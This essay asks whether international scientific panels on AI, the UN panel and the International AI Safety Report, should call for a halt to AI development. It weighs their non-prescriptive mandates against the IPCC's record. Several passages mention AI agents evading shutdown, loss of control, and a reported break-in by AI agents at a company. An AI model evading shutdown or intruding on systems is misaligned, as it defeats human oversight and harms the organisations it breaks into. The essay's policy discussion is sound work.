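# Whether international scientific panels on AI should call for a halt to development

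## What the two panels are and what a call to halt would mean

Two international panels review the science of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, a yearly survey of research on the most capable AI systems, which a group of governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. Neither panel recommends what governments should do about AI.

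Some researchers and campaigners want AI development to stop, at least until developers can show that they control what they build. The two panels are the closest thing to an official scientific voice on AI, so it matters whether they should ever join that demand, or at least name the conditions under which development should stop. A panel that did either might lose the neutrality that lets rival governments accept its findings, but if it never did, it might describe a growing danger accurately without changing how anyone responds.

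Both bodies are assessment panels, groups of experts who review existing research for governments and report what researchers know, dispute and have yet to find out. They don't run their own experiments. Governments have relied on such panels for decades, and United Nations University (2025) lists nuclear energy, conservation, biodiversity and climate change among their subjects. People most often compare the UN's AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports are meant to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive.

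A statement is policy-relevant if it bears on a choice that governments face, including by saying what would follow from each option. It is policy-prescriptive if it says which option governments should choose. For example, "Removing lead from petrol lowers the level of lead in children's blood" is policy-relevant, whereas "Governments should ban leaded petrol" is policy-prescriptive.

### The International AI Safety Report

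In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. They asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the resulting report. The first edition came out in January 2025. The team issued two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026.

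More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. A team of over thirty people wrote it and had full discretion over its content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gave only technical feedback on the draft. The nominating bodies include China, India and the European Union; the United States is not listed. Senior researchers, civil-society groups and companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) also reviewed the text, and the writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

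Bengio and colleagues describe their task as easing an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its citizens exposed. Although this is a policy problem, their report "does not make specific policy recommendations", and according to a notice beside the list of advisers, it does not endorse "any particular policy or regulatory approach". The word "specific" leaves some room for general remarks, such as that governments need better data, but not for a demand that companies stop training models.

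No treaty or UN resolution sets this rule, so the chair and the supporting governments could change it more easily than the UN panel could change its own.

### Resolution 79/325, clause by clause

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly, where all member states sit, adopted the Global Digital Compact and with it decided to create a scientific panel on AI. It set out the details in resolution 79/325, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the panel, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

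The preamble confines the panel to the non-military domain, and its members have read this strictly. The *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

Paragraph 1 sets up a panel of 40 members, who serve for three years "in their personal capacity", so none of them speaks for a government or an employer. They assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". They present this assessment in a yearly summary report, which is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and includes any thematic briefs the panel thinks are needed. The clause on briefs lets the panel respond faster, because it can choose its own subject and timing. The panel first used it on 21 September 2026, for a brief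 on a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the company Hugging Face. The briefs must also be "non-prescriptive", because the wording makes them part of the summary report.

The UN panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Bengio also leads the Safety Report, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to it. The panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year.

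Paragraph 2 requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their independence, and members must keep doing so after appointment. It does not disqualify anyone who has a conflict. Four of the forty members hold their main job at a large American technology company, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). In September 2026, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

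Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may be UN employees. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Assembly made the appointments in February 2026, with the United States opposed.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is separate from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and other groups discuss policy and receive the panel's report. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel plans its next annual report for the second, in New York in May 2027. Like the panel, the Dialogue has no power to regulate, so it could not order anyone to stop development even if the panel called for a halt.

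The General Assembly did not define "prescriptive" in the resolution or give anyone outside the panel the job of enforcing the rule against prescription. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports, but the United Nations' *FAQ* states that the AI panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Oweke, who negotiated on the resolution for a bloc of 134 developing countries, adds that governments failed to agree on detailed operating principles and left the panel's leadership to write its own rules of procedure. In practice, then, the panel decides for itself what counts as prescriptive. Governments can object afterwards, and under paragraph 12 the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in its eighty-second session.

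### When "non-prescriptive" entered the text

The negotiators went through six versions before the final one, and added the word "non-prescriptive" late. The first version, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) of 28 February, described a panel whose assessments would "inform evidence-based policy decisions". It also tasked the panel with offering "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". It contained neither "policy-relevant" nor "non-prescriptive".

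The zero draft of 19 March, which the business federation ICC (2025) reprinted with comments, contained neither term and no longer mentioned early warnings. No later version mentioned them either, although the United Nations now describes the panel to the public as an "early-warning system". ICC had a different concern and wanted a clear statement that the panel would distil existing knowledge and do no new research. The final wording, which refers to "existing research", comes close to that request.

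The first revision of the draft resolution, on 15 May, introduced the term "policy-relevant", judging by the summary in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Delegations discussed this draft three times, the last on 28 May, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, on 4 June, called the report "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* listed "non-prescriptive" first among the changes and called it a "clarification", as though most people had already assumed that the report would not be prescriptive.

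The clause on prescription stayed the same from then through the final resolution, while the text around it changed. The third revision, which the United Nations issued on 24 June, required candidates to disclose their interests, which the second had only encouraged. The fourth, issued on 17 July, extended the non-military limit from the resolution to the panel's own activities. The two diplomats in charge of the talks, Chan Valverde (2025) of Costa Rica and a Spanish colleague, put that draft under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a government objects by a deadline, here 1 p.m. the next day. The resolution of 26 August nevertheless differs from the July draft on nominations and on what the Dialogue should produce, so some bargaining evidently continued.

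There is no recorded dispute over the "non-prescriptive" rule, although an alternative had been proposed. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025), in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, asked for a panel that would give recommendations whether or not governments had requested them, but there is no sign that a government took up the idea. Oweke recalls a dispute over independence, in which developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, but reports none over "non-prescriptive". The drafts do not identify who proposed the word, and the delegations bargained in informal sessions, so the lack of a recorded dispute is only modest evidence that the rule had general support. It does count against the idea that the rule was a hard-won concession to one side.

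### Five things a panel might say about a halt

A call to halt is a panel's statement, in its own name, that some AI development should stop, such as all training of models above a certain size or one dangerous line of research. Panels can also make several weaker statements about a halt, and people who argue about whether a panel should "support a pause" often have different statements in mind. The table orders them from weakest to strongest. A pause condition is a situation, described in advance, in which development is supposed to stop.

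| What the panel does | Sample sentence | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists a pause among the options | "Proposals for managing these risks include licensing, outside audits and a temporary pause in training the largest models." | Allowed | Allowed |
| States what would follow from pausing or not pausing | "A one-year pause would give evaluators time to test existing models and would delay medical uses that depend on better ones." | Allowed, for non-military AI | Allowed |
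| Reports that events have met a pause condition set by others | "Two models released this year meet the condition that governments set for suspending training." | Unclear | Unclear |
| Proposes pause conditions itself | "Developers should stop training when a model can evade shutdown in most tests." | Barred in this form | Barred in this form |
| Calls for a halt outright | "Governments should now stop the training of models more capable than today's." | Barred | Barred |

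Listing a pause as an option only describes it, and one of the panels already does something like this. Bengio and colleagues tabulate the safety frameworks of AI companies, including OpenAI's commitment to halt development of models at its "Critical" risk level until safeguards are adequate, and a similar commitment from Meta. They record these policies without endorsing them.

Both mandates cover stating consequences, because that is what "policy-relevant" means. The UN panel faces two practical limits, however. It can synthesise only existing research, so it has little to report on a kind of pause that nobody has studied. Its non-military remit may be the more serious limit, because a government considering a pause will want to know what a rival's armed forces could gain in the meantime, and the panel is not allowed to assess that.

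The strongest statement of this sort is a conditional finding of the form "if the aim is X, then Y is required". An example would be "If governments want to keep the chance of losing control of such a system below one in a thousand, training must stop at this level." Here Y is a halt, but governments still choose X. The UN panel seems to consider this form permissible, at least on less contentious subjects. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states, "Closing the digital divide will require new mechanisms", and readers don't take this as an order to close the divide.

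The panels' mandates do not cover pause conditions set by others. The existing conditions come mainly from companies, and they are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies on whether they had a policy of pausing development when they could not achieve adequate safeguards. Four scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta committed to stopping in some circumstances, though Meta's commitment applied only where a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down.

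A panel that found such a condition met would be stating a fact, not choosing among options, which is a good argument that the mandates permit it. Bengio and colleagues came close to this when they wrote that several developers had announced in 2025 that new models triggered early-warning alerts, or that further tests might show the models had crossed capability thresholds. But those thresholds led to extra safeguards, not a halt, and the writers were relaying the companies' own announcements. To certify independently that a model had crossed a threshold, a panel would need access to the model, which neither panel has the power to demand. An automatic halt also raises a problem of principle, because the scientists who make the finding are in effect the ones who trigger the halt, even if governments set the rule.

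The General Assembly could settle the matter by assigning the job to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel wrote in July 2026 that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which at least does not rule this one out.

Proposing conditions for a pause differs from the statements the panels are permitted to make, because choosing a threshold also means choosing how much risk is tolerable. Both mandates bar a panel from saying that development should pause when a threshold is reached. A panel could still achieve most of the same purpose by listing thresholds that outside researchers have proposed, or by tying a threshold to an aim that governments have already declared. Both mandates permit such statements.

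The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI clearly rules out an outright call to halt. In its FAQ, the United Nations answers the question of whether the panel seeks to slow down AI innovation by saying that the panel will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". This restriction applies to the panel as a body. Members serve in their personal capacity, and the resolution does not forbid them to hold or publish opinions. When the *Preliminary Report* came out, Ressa said in the panel's press release that the risks of the present trajectory "are too high". If Ressa had also demanded a halt, that would have been a co-chair's view, regardless of how newspapers reported it. The General Assembly would have to change the resolution before the panel itself could demand a halt within its mandate.

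## How the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy works

The IPCC has worked under a rule against prescribing policy for far longer than either AI panel has existed, so its record is the best evidence of what such a rule allows. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988 to assess research on climate change. Its members are 195 governments. Volunteer scientists write the reports, but the governments decide what the reports cover and whether to endorse them.

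### The wording of the rule

The IPCC's founders asked it for recommendations. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper on what AI researchers could learn from the IPCC, quotes the 1988 mandate, which called for a "comprehensive review and recommendations" on climate science, the effects of climate change and possible responses.

The rule against taking sides is in the *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, which member governments approved in 1998 and had amended four times by 2013. Under paragraph 2, IPCC reports "should be neutral with respect to policy" (IPCC, 2013), but authors may deal objectively with scientific, technical and socio-economic factors that matter for applying particular policies, such as a carbon tax's effect on emissions and prices.

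In its procedures for preparing reports, the IPCC (2013) defines the Summary for Policymakers, the short version at the front of a report, as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The best-known formula, "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", appears in communications guidance that the IPCC (2011) adopted after an outside review. Under this guidance, anyone who speaks for the IPCC must avoid advocating climate policies, or appearing to, and its leaders should be wary of giving personal opinions on climate policy in public. The General Assembly placed no such limit on the members of its AI panel.

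"Neutral" is a stricter standard than "non-prescriptive". A report that described one policy's drawbacks at length and barely mentioned its benefits would not be neutral, even if it prescribed nothing. The clause on the UN AI panel's report uses "non-prescriptive" and omits "neutral".

### From first draft to line-by-line approval

Governments agree on the scope and outline of an IPCC report before anyone writes it, and they and observer organisations nominate possible authors. Elected officers of the IPCC choose the author teams from these nominees and other experts they know of. The authors then write a first draft from published research, most of it peer-reviewed, and must describe competing views that have significant scientific support. Other experts comment on this draft, usually for eight weeks. The authors revise it and send it to governments and experts for at least eight more weeks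 of comment.

According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018), 91 authors and 133 contributing authors prepared the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, citing more than 6,000 works and considering about 42,000 comments.

Governments "accept" the full report as a whole, which signifies that they find it comprehensive, objective and balanced. They do not debate its sentences, and its cover carries a notice that it is "not approved in detail". The Summary for Policymakers needs "approval", a much stricter process in which delegates meet for about a week and go through the text line by line until they agree. The IPCC (2024) describes this as a dialogue between the governments that will use the report and the scientists who wrote it. The scientists attend to ensure that every change is consistent with the full report. If delegates cannot reach consensus,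 the *Principles* require them to explain their differing views and to record these on request.

In effect, governments can delete a sentence that the research supports, but the authors can stop them from adding one that it doesn't. The procedure also makes the rule against prescription partly redundant, because even without the rule, the sentence "Governments should stop burning coal" would need the agreement of governments that burn and sell coal.

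Mach, Freeman and colleagues found, however, that the summaries generally grow during government review and approval, by 17 percent or more. They also credit the procedure with building "joint ownership" of the findings, because a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily treat it as somebody else's opinion.

### What governments cut in Berlin

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on limiting emissions. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the scientists in charge, compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators who choose the route. By the end of the week, the delegates had removed some of the scientists' material from the summary.

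The draft summary included graphs of emissions by region and by national income, using the World Bank's four income groups. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records three days of argument over them. The IPCC authors defended the grouping by saying that income explained a country's emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. Opponents, mostly developing countries, replied that a World Bank category did not belong in climate policy and that a country's income at one moment did not reflect its history. They also pointed out that negotiators would draw on the summary in talks on a new climate agreement. The Third Pole, a news site, cited press reports of a fear that the graphs would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the burden of climate action.

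The authors offered to remove almost every mention of "income", but some governments still objected. Delegates then deleted four figures and the accompanying paragraphs. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others also opposed any reference to the deleted material, and delegates removed two pointers to chapters that discussed the income groups. Germany tried unsuccessfully to restore a sentence from an earlier draft, which said that ten countries had produced about 70 percent of carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2010. The graphs remained publicly available in the full report, but few ministers read full IPCC reports.

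The neutrality rule did not require any of this, since a graph of past emissions is not a policy recommendation. The consensus requirement did not either, because the *Principles* allowed the meeting to keep the graphs and record the objections. Delegates did roughly that in 2018, when Saudi Arabia and Egypt opposed a sentence on what countries had promised under the Paris Agreement. Jim Skea, the scientist who was chairing, proposed accepting the version with the most support, and the two governments asked for their opposition to be recorded.

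Delegates in Berlin also objected to parts of the draft by calling them prescriptive. The draft stated that emissions would fall by 40 to 70 percent by 2050 in scenarios that kept warming below 2°C. Several developing countries called these numbers prescriptive and wanted them removed, while some developed countries thought they simply described what the models showed. The numbers stayed in because the authors made the condition more explicit and because the final text also gave the reductions that went with weaker targets. Some developing countries made the same complaint about a reference to opening up markets. Governments tend to see a finding as prescriptive when it bears closely on a choice they dislike, and some would surely make the same complaint about a conditional finding on halting AI training.

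### "Dangerous" as a value judgement

The IPCC has come closest to the question of a halt in its treatment of the word "dangerous" in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. In Article 2 of the 1992 treaty, governments set the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they did not specify that level. Setting it would also largely determine when emissions had to stop rising and how far they had to fall, so a scientific finding that a certain level was dangerous would have worked much like a pause condition.

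The IPCC declined to define how much climate change is dangerous. In its 2001 synthesis report, it called such decisions "value judgments determined through socio-political processes", for which science can supply evidence. The IPCC (2007) repeated that science could only partly support a definition, because people also have to judge which effects are unacceptable.

Instead, the IPCC described how risk rises with temperature. In 2001 it sorted the effects of climate change into five "reasons for concern" and drew a coloured bar for each, running from white to red as the world warms. People soon called these diagrams "burning embers". *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scale has had four levels since 2014: undetectable, moderate, high and very high. In the more recent reports, experts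 first judge individually how much warming it takes to step from one level to the next, then compare and discuss their answers over several rounds. The table gives some of the steps that *Special Report* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) identified for the IPCC's report on 1.5°C.

| Reason for concern | Examples | Step in risk | Warming at which the step occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Coral reefs, Arctic indigenous peoples | High to very high | 1.5–2°C |
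| Extreme weather events | Heatwaves, heavy rain | Moderate to high | 1–1.5°C |
| Distribution of impacts | Harm that falls mainly on particular groups | Moderate to high | 1.5–2°C |
| Global aggregate impacts | Worldwide economic damage, loss of species | Moderate to high | 1.5–2.5°C |
| Large-scale singular events | Break-up of the Greenland ice sheet | Moderate to high | 1–2.5°C |

The diagrams still depend on someone's judgement of how much damage counts as "high", and philosophers disagree about whether scientists can make that judgement without relying on values. But even a reader who accepts every step in the table can ask whether cheaper energy is worth a high risk to coral reefs, and the authors leave that question to governments.

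### The 1.5°C report as a conditional finding

Governments eventually chose the limits on warming themselves. They had settled on 2°C by 2010, and in the Paris Agreement of December 2015 they undertook to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Scientists had some influence on this choice. According to the IPCC's *Special Report* (2018), the findings of a formal dialogue with experts fed into the draft of the Paris decision. In that decision, governments also invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on emission pathways compatible with it. The IPCC accepted in April 2016, and governments approved its report's summary in October 2018.

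An emission pathway is a possible course of emissions over the century, which researchers calculate with computer models. Allen and colleagues looked at pathways in which warming stays below 1.5°C or exceeds it only slightly for a time. In these, net CO₂ emissions fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, when people remove as much CO₂ from the air as they add. In most pathways that keep warming below 2°C, emissions fall by only about 25 percent by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070.

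The finding for the stricter limit can be restated roughly as "If the aim is to limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, then net CO₂ emissions have to fall by almost half by 2030 and to zero by about mid-century." The words "have to" make this slightly stronger than the original, because the 45 percent cut by 2030 is a typical value rather than a strict minimum. The middle half of the pathways ranges from 40 to 60 percent.

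Delegates were sensitive to that difference. Andy Reisinger, who reported on their discussion of a figure showing four sample pathways, described a "tension" between giving useful numbers and avoiding prescription. They resolved it by adding a note that the four pathways "do not indicate requirements". The note is compatible with the main text, which states that staying within 1.5°C "would require rapid and far-reaching transitions" in energy, land use, cities and industry. No single pathway is compulsory, because others also reach the goal, but all of them require deep cuts in emissions.

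In the approved summary's 1.5°C pathways, coal's share of the world's electricity falls to almost nothing by 2050. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United States, among others, had opposed singling out one fossil fuel, and delegates settled the dispute by covering other energy sources as well. Governments of countries that mine and burn coal approved the text because it described what followed from a limit they had already adopted. An AI panel could cite this as a precedent for reporting what an aim implies for the training of new models.

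The report's most compact finding is the carbon budget, the amount of CO₂ that people can still emit before warming exceeds a given limit. The idea of a budget makes sense because peak warming depends mainly on the total CO₂ emitted before emissions reach net zero, with a smaller contribution from other gases. Allen and colleagues estimated that the budget remaining at the end of 2017 was 420 billion tonnes for a 66 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 580 billion tonnes for a 50 percent chance.

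People were emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. At a constant rate, the smaller budget would last

420 ÷ 42 = 10 years,

or until the end of 2027, and the larger one almost 14 years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, the average rate would be half as high and the smaller budget would last 20 years. The budget therefore does not fix a date by itself. The date depends on how quickly emissions fall in the meantime.

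The carbon budget also depends on how much risk people will accept. The Paris Agreement sets a temperature limit but doesn't specify a probability of staying within it, so the IPCC gave a budget for each of two probabilities and did not choose between them. It also reported that uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could shift the budget by 400 billion tonnes in either direction, almost as much as the smaller budget itself. Another way of measuring global temperature would raise the smaller budget to 570 billion tonnes.

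### How the finding became a deadline

Some reporters wrote that the world economy had to become carbon neutral by 2050 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. Headline writers often left out this condition and gave the world "twelve years", the time from the report's publication in 2018 to the 2030 milestone in its pathways. Many readers mistook this for the time left before a catastrophe. Allen and colleagues expected warming to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate, with risks that increase gradually below and above that level.

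Campaigners did something similar with the carbon budget. *The global carbon budget for 1.5°C runs out in 2030*, a page on the campaigning website Carbon Independent, converts a newer IPCC estimate of 400 billion tonnes into a date and concludes that "immediate radical action is needed" to phase out fossil fuels. The IPCC supplied the estimate, but the date assumes that emissions carry on much as before, and the call for action is the campaigners' own.

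The IPCC followed its rule, but the public still heard a deadline. A conditional finding can have much of the force of a demand, which is encouraging for people who want an AI panel to influence events. It is also a warning for those who worry about a panel's neutrality, because careful wording protects a panel only among people who read it. If the UN's AI panel wrote that a certain level of safety required ending some kind of training, many newspapers would report that UN scientists wanted to stop AI.

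### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Many proposals for an international AI panel have used the IPCC as a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), for example, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI along the lines of the IPCC and the panels on biodiversity and ozone. Pearce and Mahony (2023), in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, were less sure that others should copy the IPCC, and asked in their subtitle whether it was a "Transferable Model or Cautionary Tale".

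The comparison holds best for value judgements. Research alone cannot settle how much risk from AI is acceptable, just as it could not settle which interference with the climate was dangerous. An AI panel could still describe how particular risks grow as models become more capable, much as the IPCC's "burning embers" diagrams show how climate risks grow with temperature. It could also work out what an agreed goal would require. But governments have not yet agreed on a goal for AI as definite as 1.5°C, so a panel would have to choose one itself or take one from the research literature, and its finding would carry less weight.

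The clearest difference between the IPCC and the two AI panels is that governments approve the IPCC's summaries. Delegates with opposed interests check every line for hidden recommendations, so each approved sentence has the consent of both oil exporters and small island states. Nobody checks the AI panels' reports this way. Either panel could therefore publish a blunt finding about a halt that an IPCC session would never approve, but governments could more easily disown it.

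*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays advice from Pouget and Dennis that the UN panel should involve policymakers, as the IPCC does, and cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, so that more countries take part. But participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observed that the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk, and they expected an AI body to face similar pressure. The deletions in Berlin support their worry, because a government with leading AI companies would have just as strong a motive to remove an unwelcome graph. Line-by-line approval would probably make findings about a halt rarer but harder to ignore.

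AI is also a much newer subject for this kind of assessment. Climate scientists had spent decades working out how emissions affect temperature before the IPCC published a budget for 1.5°C. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* notes that little in AI has ever depended on researchers reaching a consensus. No one has found a quantity that can be tied to AI risk the way tonnes of CO₂ can be tied to warming. Computing power is easy to count, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount, so a fixed "computing budget" would not correspond to a fixed level of risk. Until researchers can link a measurable quantity to the risk, an AI panel can write conditional findings only in loose terms.

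The IPCC's process is also slow. A full assessment takes about six years, and even the special report on 1.5°C appeared almost three years after governments asked for it. That delay is tolerable for a carbon budget that will last a decade or more. But AI companies can release several generations of models in three years, so a finding about the first of them may no longer apply to the models on sale when the report comes out. The AI panels work faster, but they could hardly publish every year if governments also had to approve each line.

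The hardest difference to overcome may be that AI companies own so much of the evidence. Universities and public agencies in many countries measure temperatures and greenhouse gases and publish the results, so oil companies can't withhold this data from the IPCC. But a few developers hold the most capable AI models and decide which tests to run and what to publish. Participants in the 2026 workshop warned that these developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of their systems conservatively, and wanted institutions that could collect incident reports and usage data and use them to trigger reviews of earlier risk estimates.

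## The case for assessing without recommending

Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the co-chairs of the UN's AI panel, defend the rule against recommendations, even though they argue for particular policies in their own names. When they presented the *Preliminary Report* to journalists at the United Nations by video link on 1 July 2026, reporters kept asking for recommendations, and the co-chairs explained several times why there were none.

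### The briefing of 1 July 2026

A reporter from the Italian news agency ANSA asked what commitment they would push for at the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. According to an unofficial, automatic United Nations transcript, Ressa answered that the panel had identified the dangers and that member states would decide what to do about them.

When Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera questioned the panel, the US government had recently taken two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, out of use and had allowed them back only the night before. He asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's role. Ressa admitted that this might "sound like a cop-out", but argued that the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribed nothing, and that governments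 would do the prescribing in Geneva.

Bengio then explained that the UN had divided the work this way because making recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized", which would "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. (IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) quotes the same word.) He did not describe the mechanism, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the panel found that AI agents often evade shutdown. A government with a large AI industry can accept that finding today because doing so commits it to nothing. If the panel used the same finding to demand an end to some kind of training, the government's easiest way to resist would be to dispute the finding. Panel members who disliked the demand would have the same motive to dispute the finding during drafting.

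A reporter from the news agency AFP raised the hardest objection. The IPCC had spent decades describing and explaining climate change, she said, and "it didn't work". Many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. She asked whether the AI panel should at least be able to warn that one direction could end humanity.

Bengio answered that the UN had already given the Global Dialogue a political mandate to look for agreement on policy, and that many scientists, including Ressa and himself, also took part in policy debates outside the UN. He also said that truth and preferences were "two different kinds of objects", so mixing them distorted the truth. He gave the example of the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy cleanly apart. Ressa added that policy fails both when governments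 wait for evidence and when they act without any, so they need courage.

These replies vary in strength. The IPCC example supports a different conclusion from Bengio's. The scientists had recommended nothing, and the delegates in Berlin still cut factual graphs from their summary. That is a good reason to keep governments away from a panel's text, as the UN has done. Ressa's remark about Washington was optimistic, since the United States had opposed the panel's appointment five months earlier. The Global Dialogue cannot prescribe anything in the ordinary sense, because it has no power to regulate.

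The AFP reporter's objection also has weaknesses. The slow progress of climate policy over the past thirty years does not show that demands would have worked better, because no one can know what would have happened if the climate panel had made them. The rule allows the warning she wanted. A panel could write "If developers continue on this path, they may lose control of their systems" without recommending anything, and Bengio had said earlier in the same briefing that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

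Ressa's account of how the panel reached agreement suggests another argument for the rule. The members wrote the report in about a month and a half, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A recommendation from the same process would also be a floor. Forty people, some of whom work for AI companies, would probably settle on something much milder than a halt, such as better incident reporting. Campaigners for a halt might therefore gain little if the General Assembly lifted the rule, and governments could point to the mild recommendation as the scientists' considered view.

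### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, has developed the best-known theory behind this position. In *The Honest Broker*, which closes with the chapter *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), he distinguishes four roles that a scientist can take towards politics. American Scientist retells his illustration, in which a visitor from out of town asks where to eat:

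- A *pure scientist* describes the characteristics of a healthy diet and leaves it there.
- A *science arbiter* answers whatever factual questions the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge.
- An *issue advocate* steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant.
- An *honest broker* gives information on all the restaurants, so that the visitor can choose.

An issue advocate tries to narrow the range of choice, often to a single option, while an honest broker tries to widen it or make it clearer. In a later online series with the same title as the chapter, Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites, which list the available flights without telling anyone where to go.

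Pielke grants advocates "a noble role in any democracy", but he thinks there are too many of them and that some disguise their advocacy. He calls a scientist who presents a political preference as though it were a research finding a *stealth issue advocate*, and thinks such people do the most damage, because the public may come to see all findings as politics. He also thinks that one person can hardly be an honest broker, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant to a policy, and that a committee has a better chance. Bengio made a similar point about the International AI Safety Report in February 2026, in a session that Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) transcribes. He said that scientists who write for policymakers should claim only what they are sure of, and that they need a group of colleagues to catch them when they go further.

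On this theory, a panel that calls for a halt stops being a broker and becomes an advocate. That would be a loss, because there are already many advocates on AI and few brokers.

But an honest broker, in Pielke's theory, would do more than the two panels now do. It would set out the main options, including continued development, licensing, a pause in training the largest models and a complete halt, and explain who could expect to gain or lose from each. Omitting a halt because it is controversial would narrow the choice just as advocacy does. Bengio suggested something close to this in the February session. He saw a missing step between the evidence and the political decision, in which scientists, economists and others would describe reasonable options, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each. "We shouldn't make those choices," he said, "but we can help make it easy for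 policymakers."

Some scholars doubt that anyone can play the honest broker. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that every analysis serves somebody's interests and values. Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan" admits this, but tries to help solve a shared problem instead of narrowing the public's choice. Pielke's own criticism of the IPCC gives these scholars some support. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, he accuses it of stealth issue advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis. If the IPCC falls short of his standard even though governments check every line of its summaries, the AI panels probably will too. A defender of the rule can answer that governments that disagree will still find an imperfect broker more useful than an open partisan.

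### Who may impose the costs of a halt

The democratic argument is about who has the right to decide on a halt. A halt would cost investors and employees money, and it might delay medicines for people who are ill now. Poorer countries that have seen few of AI's benefits would wait longer for them. Expertise in AI doesn't qualify the forty members of the UN panel to weigh a patient's delayed treatment against a small chance of catastrophe. Voters didn't elect them and can't remove them if the halt turns out badly.

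*Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Pielke thinks most policy disputes come from differences over values, which more research cannot settle. He holds that such conflicts belong in politics. He also warns that politicians like to hand hard decisions to scientists to avoid blame. A panel's call for a halt would let them deflect blame both for stopping AI development and for having waited until scientists demanded it.

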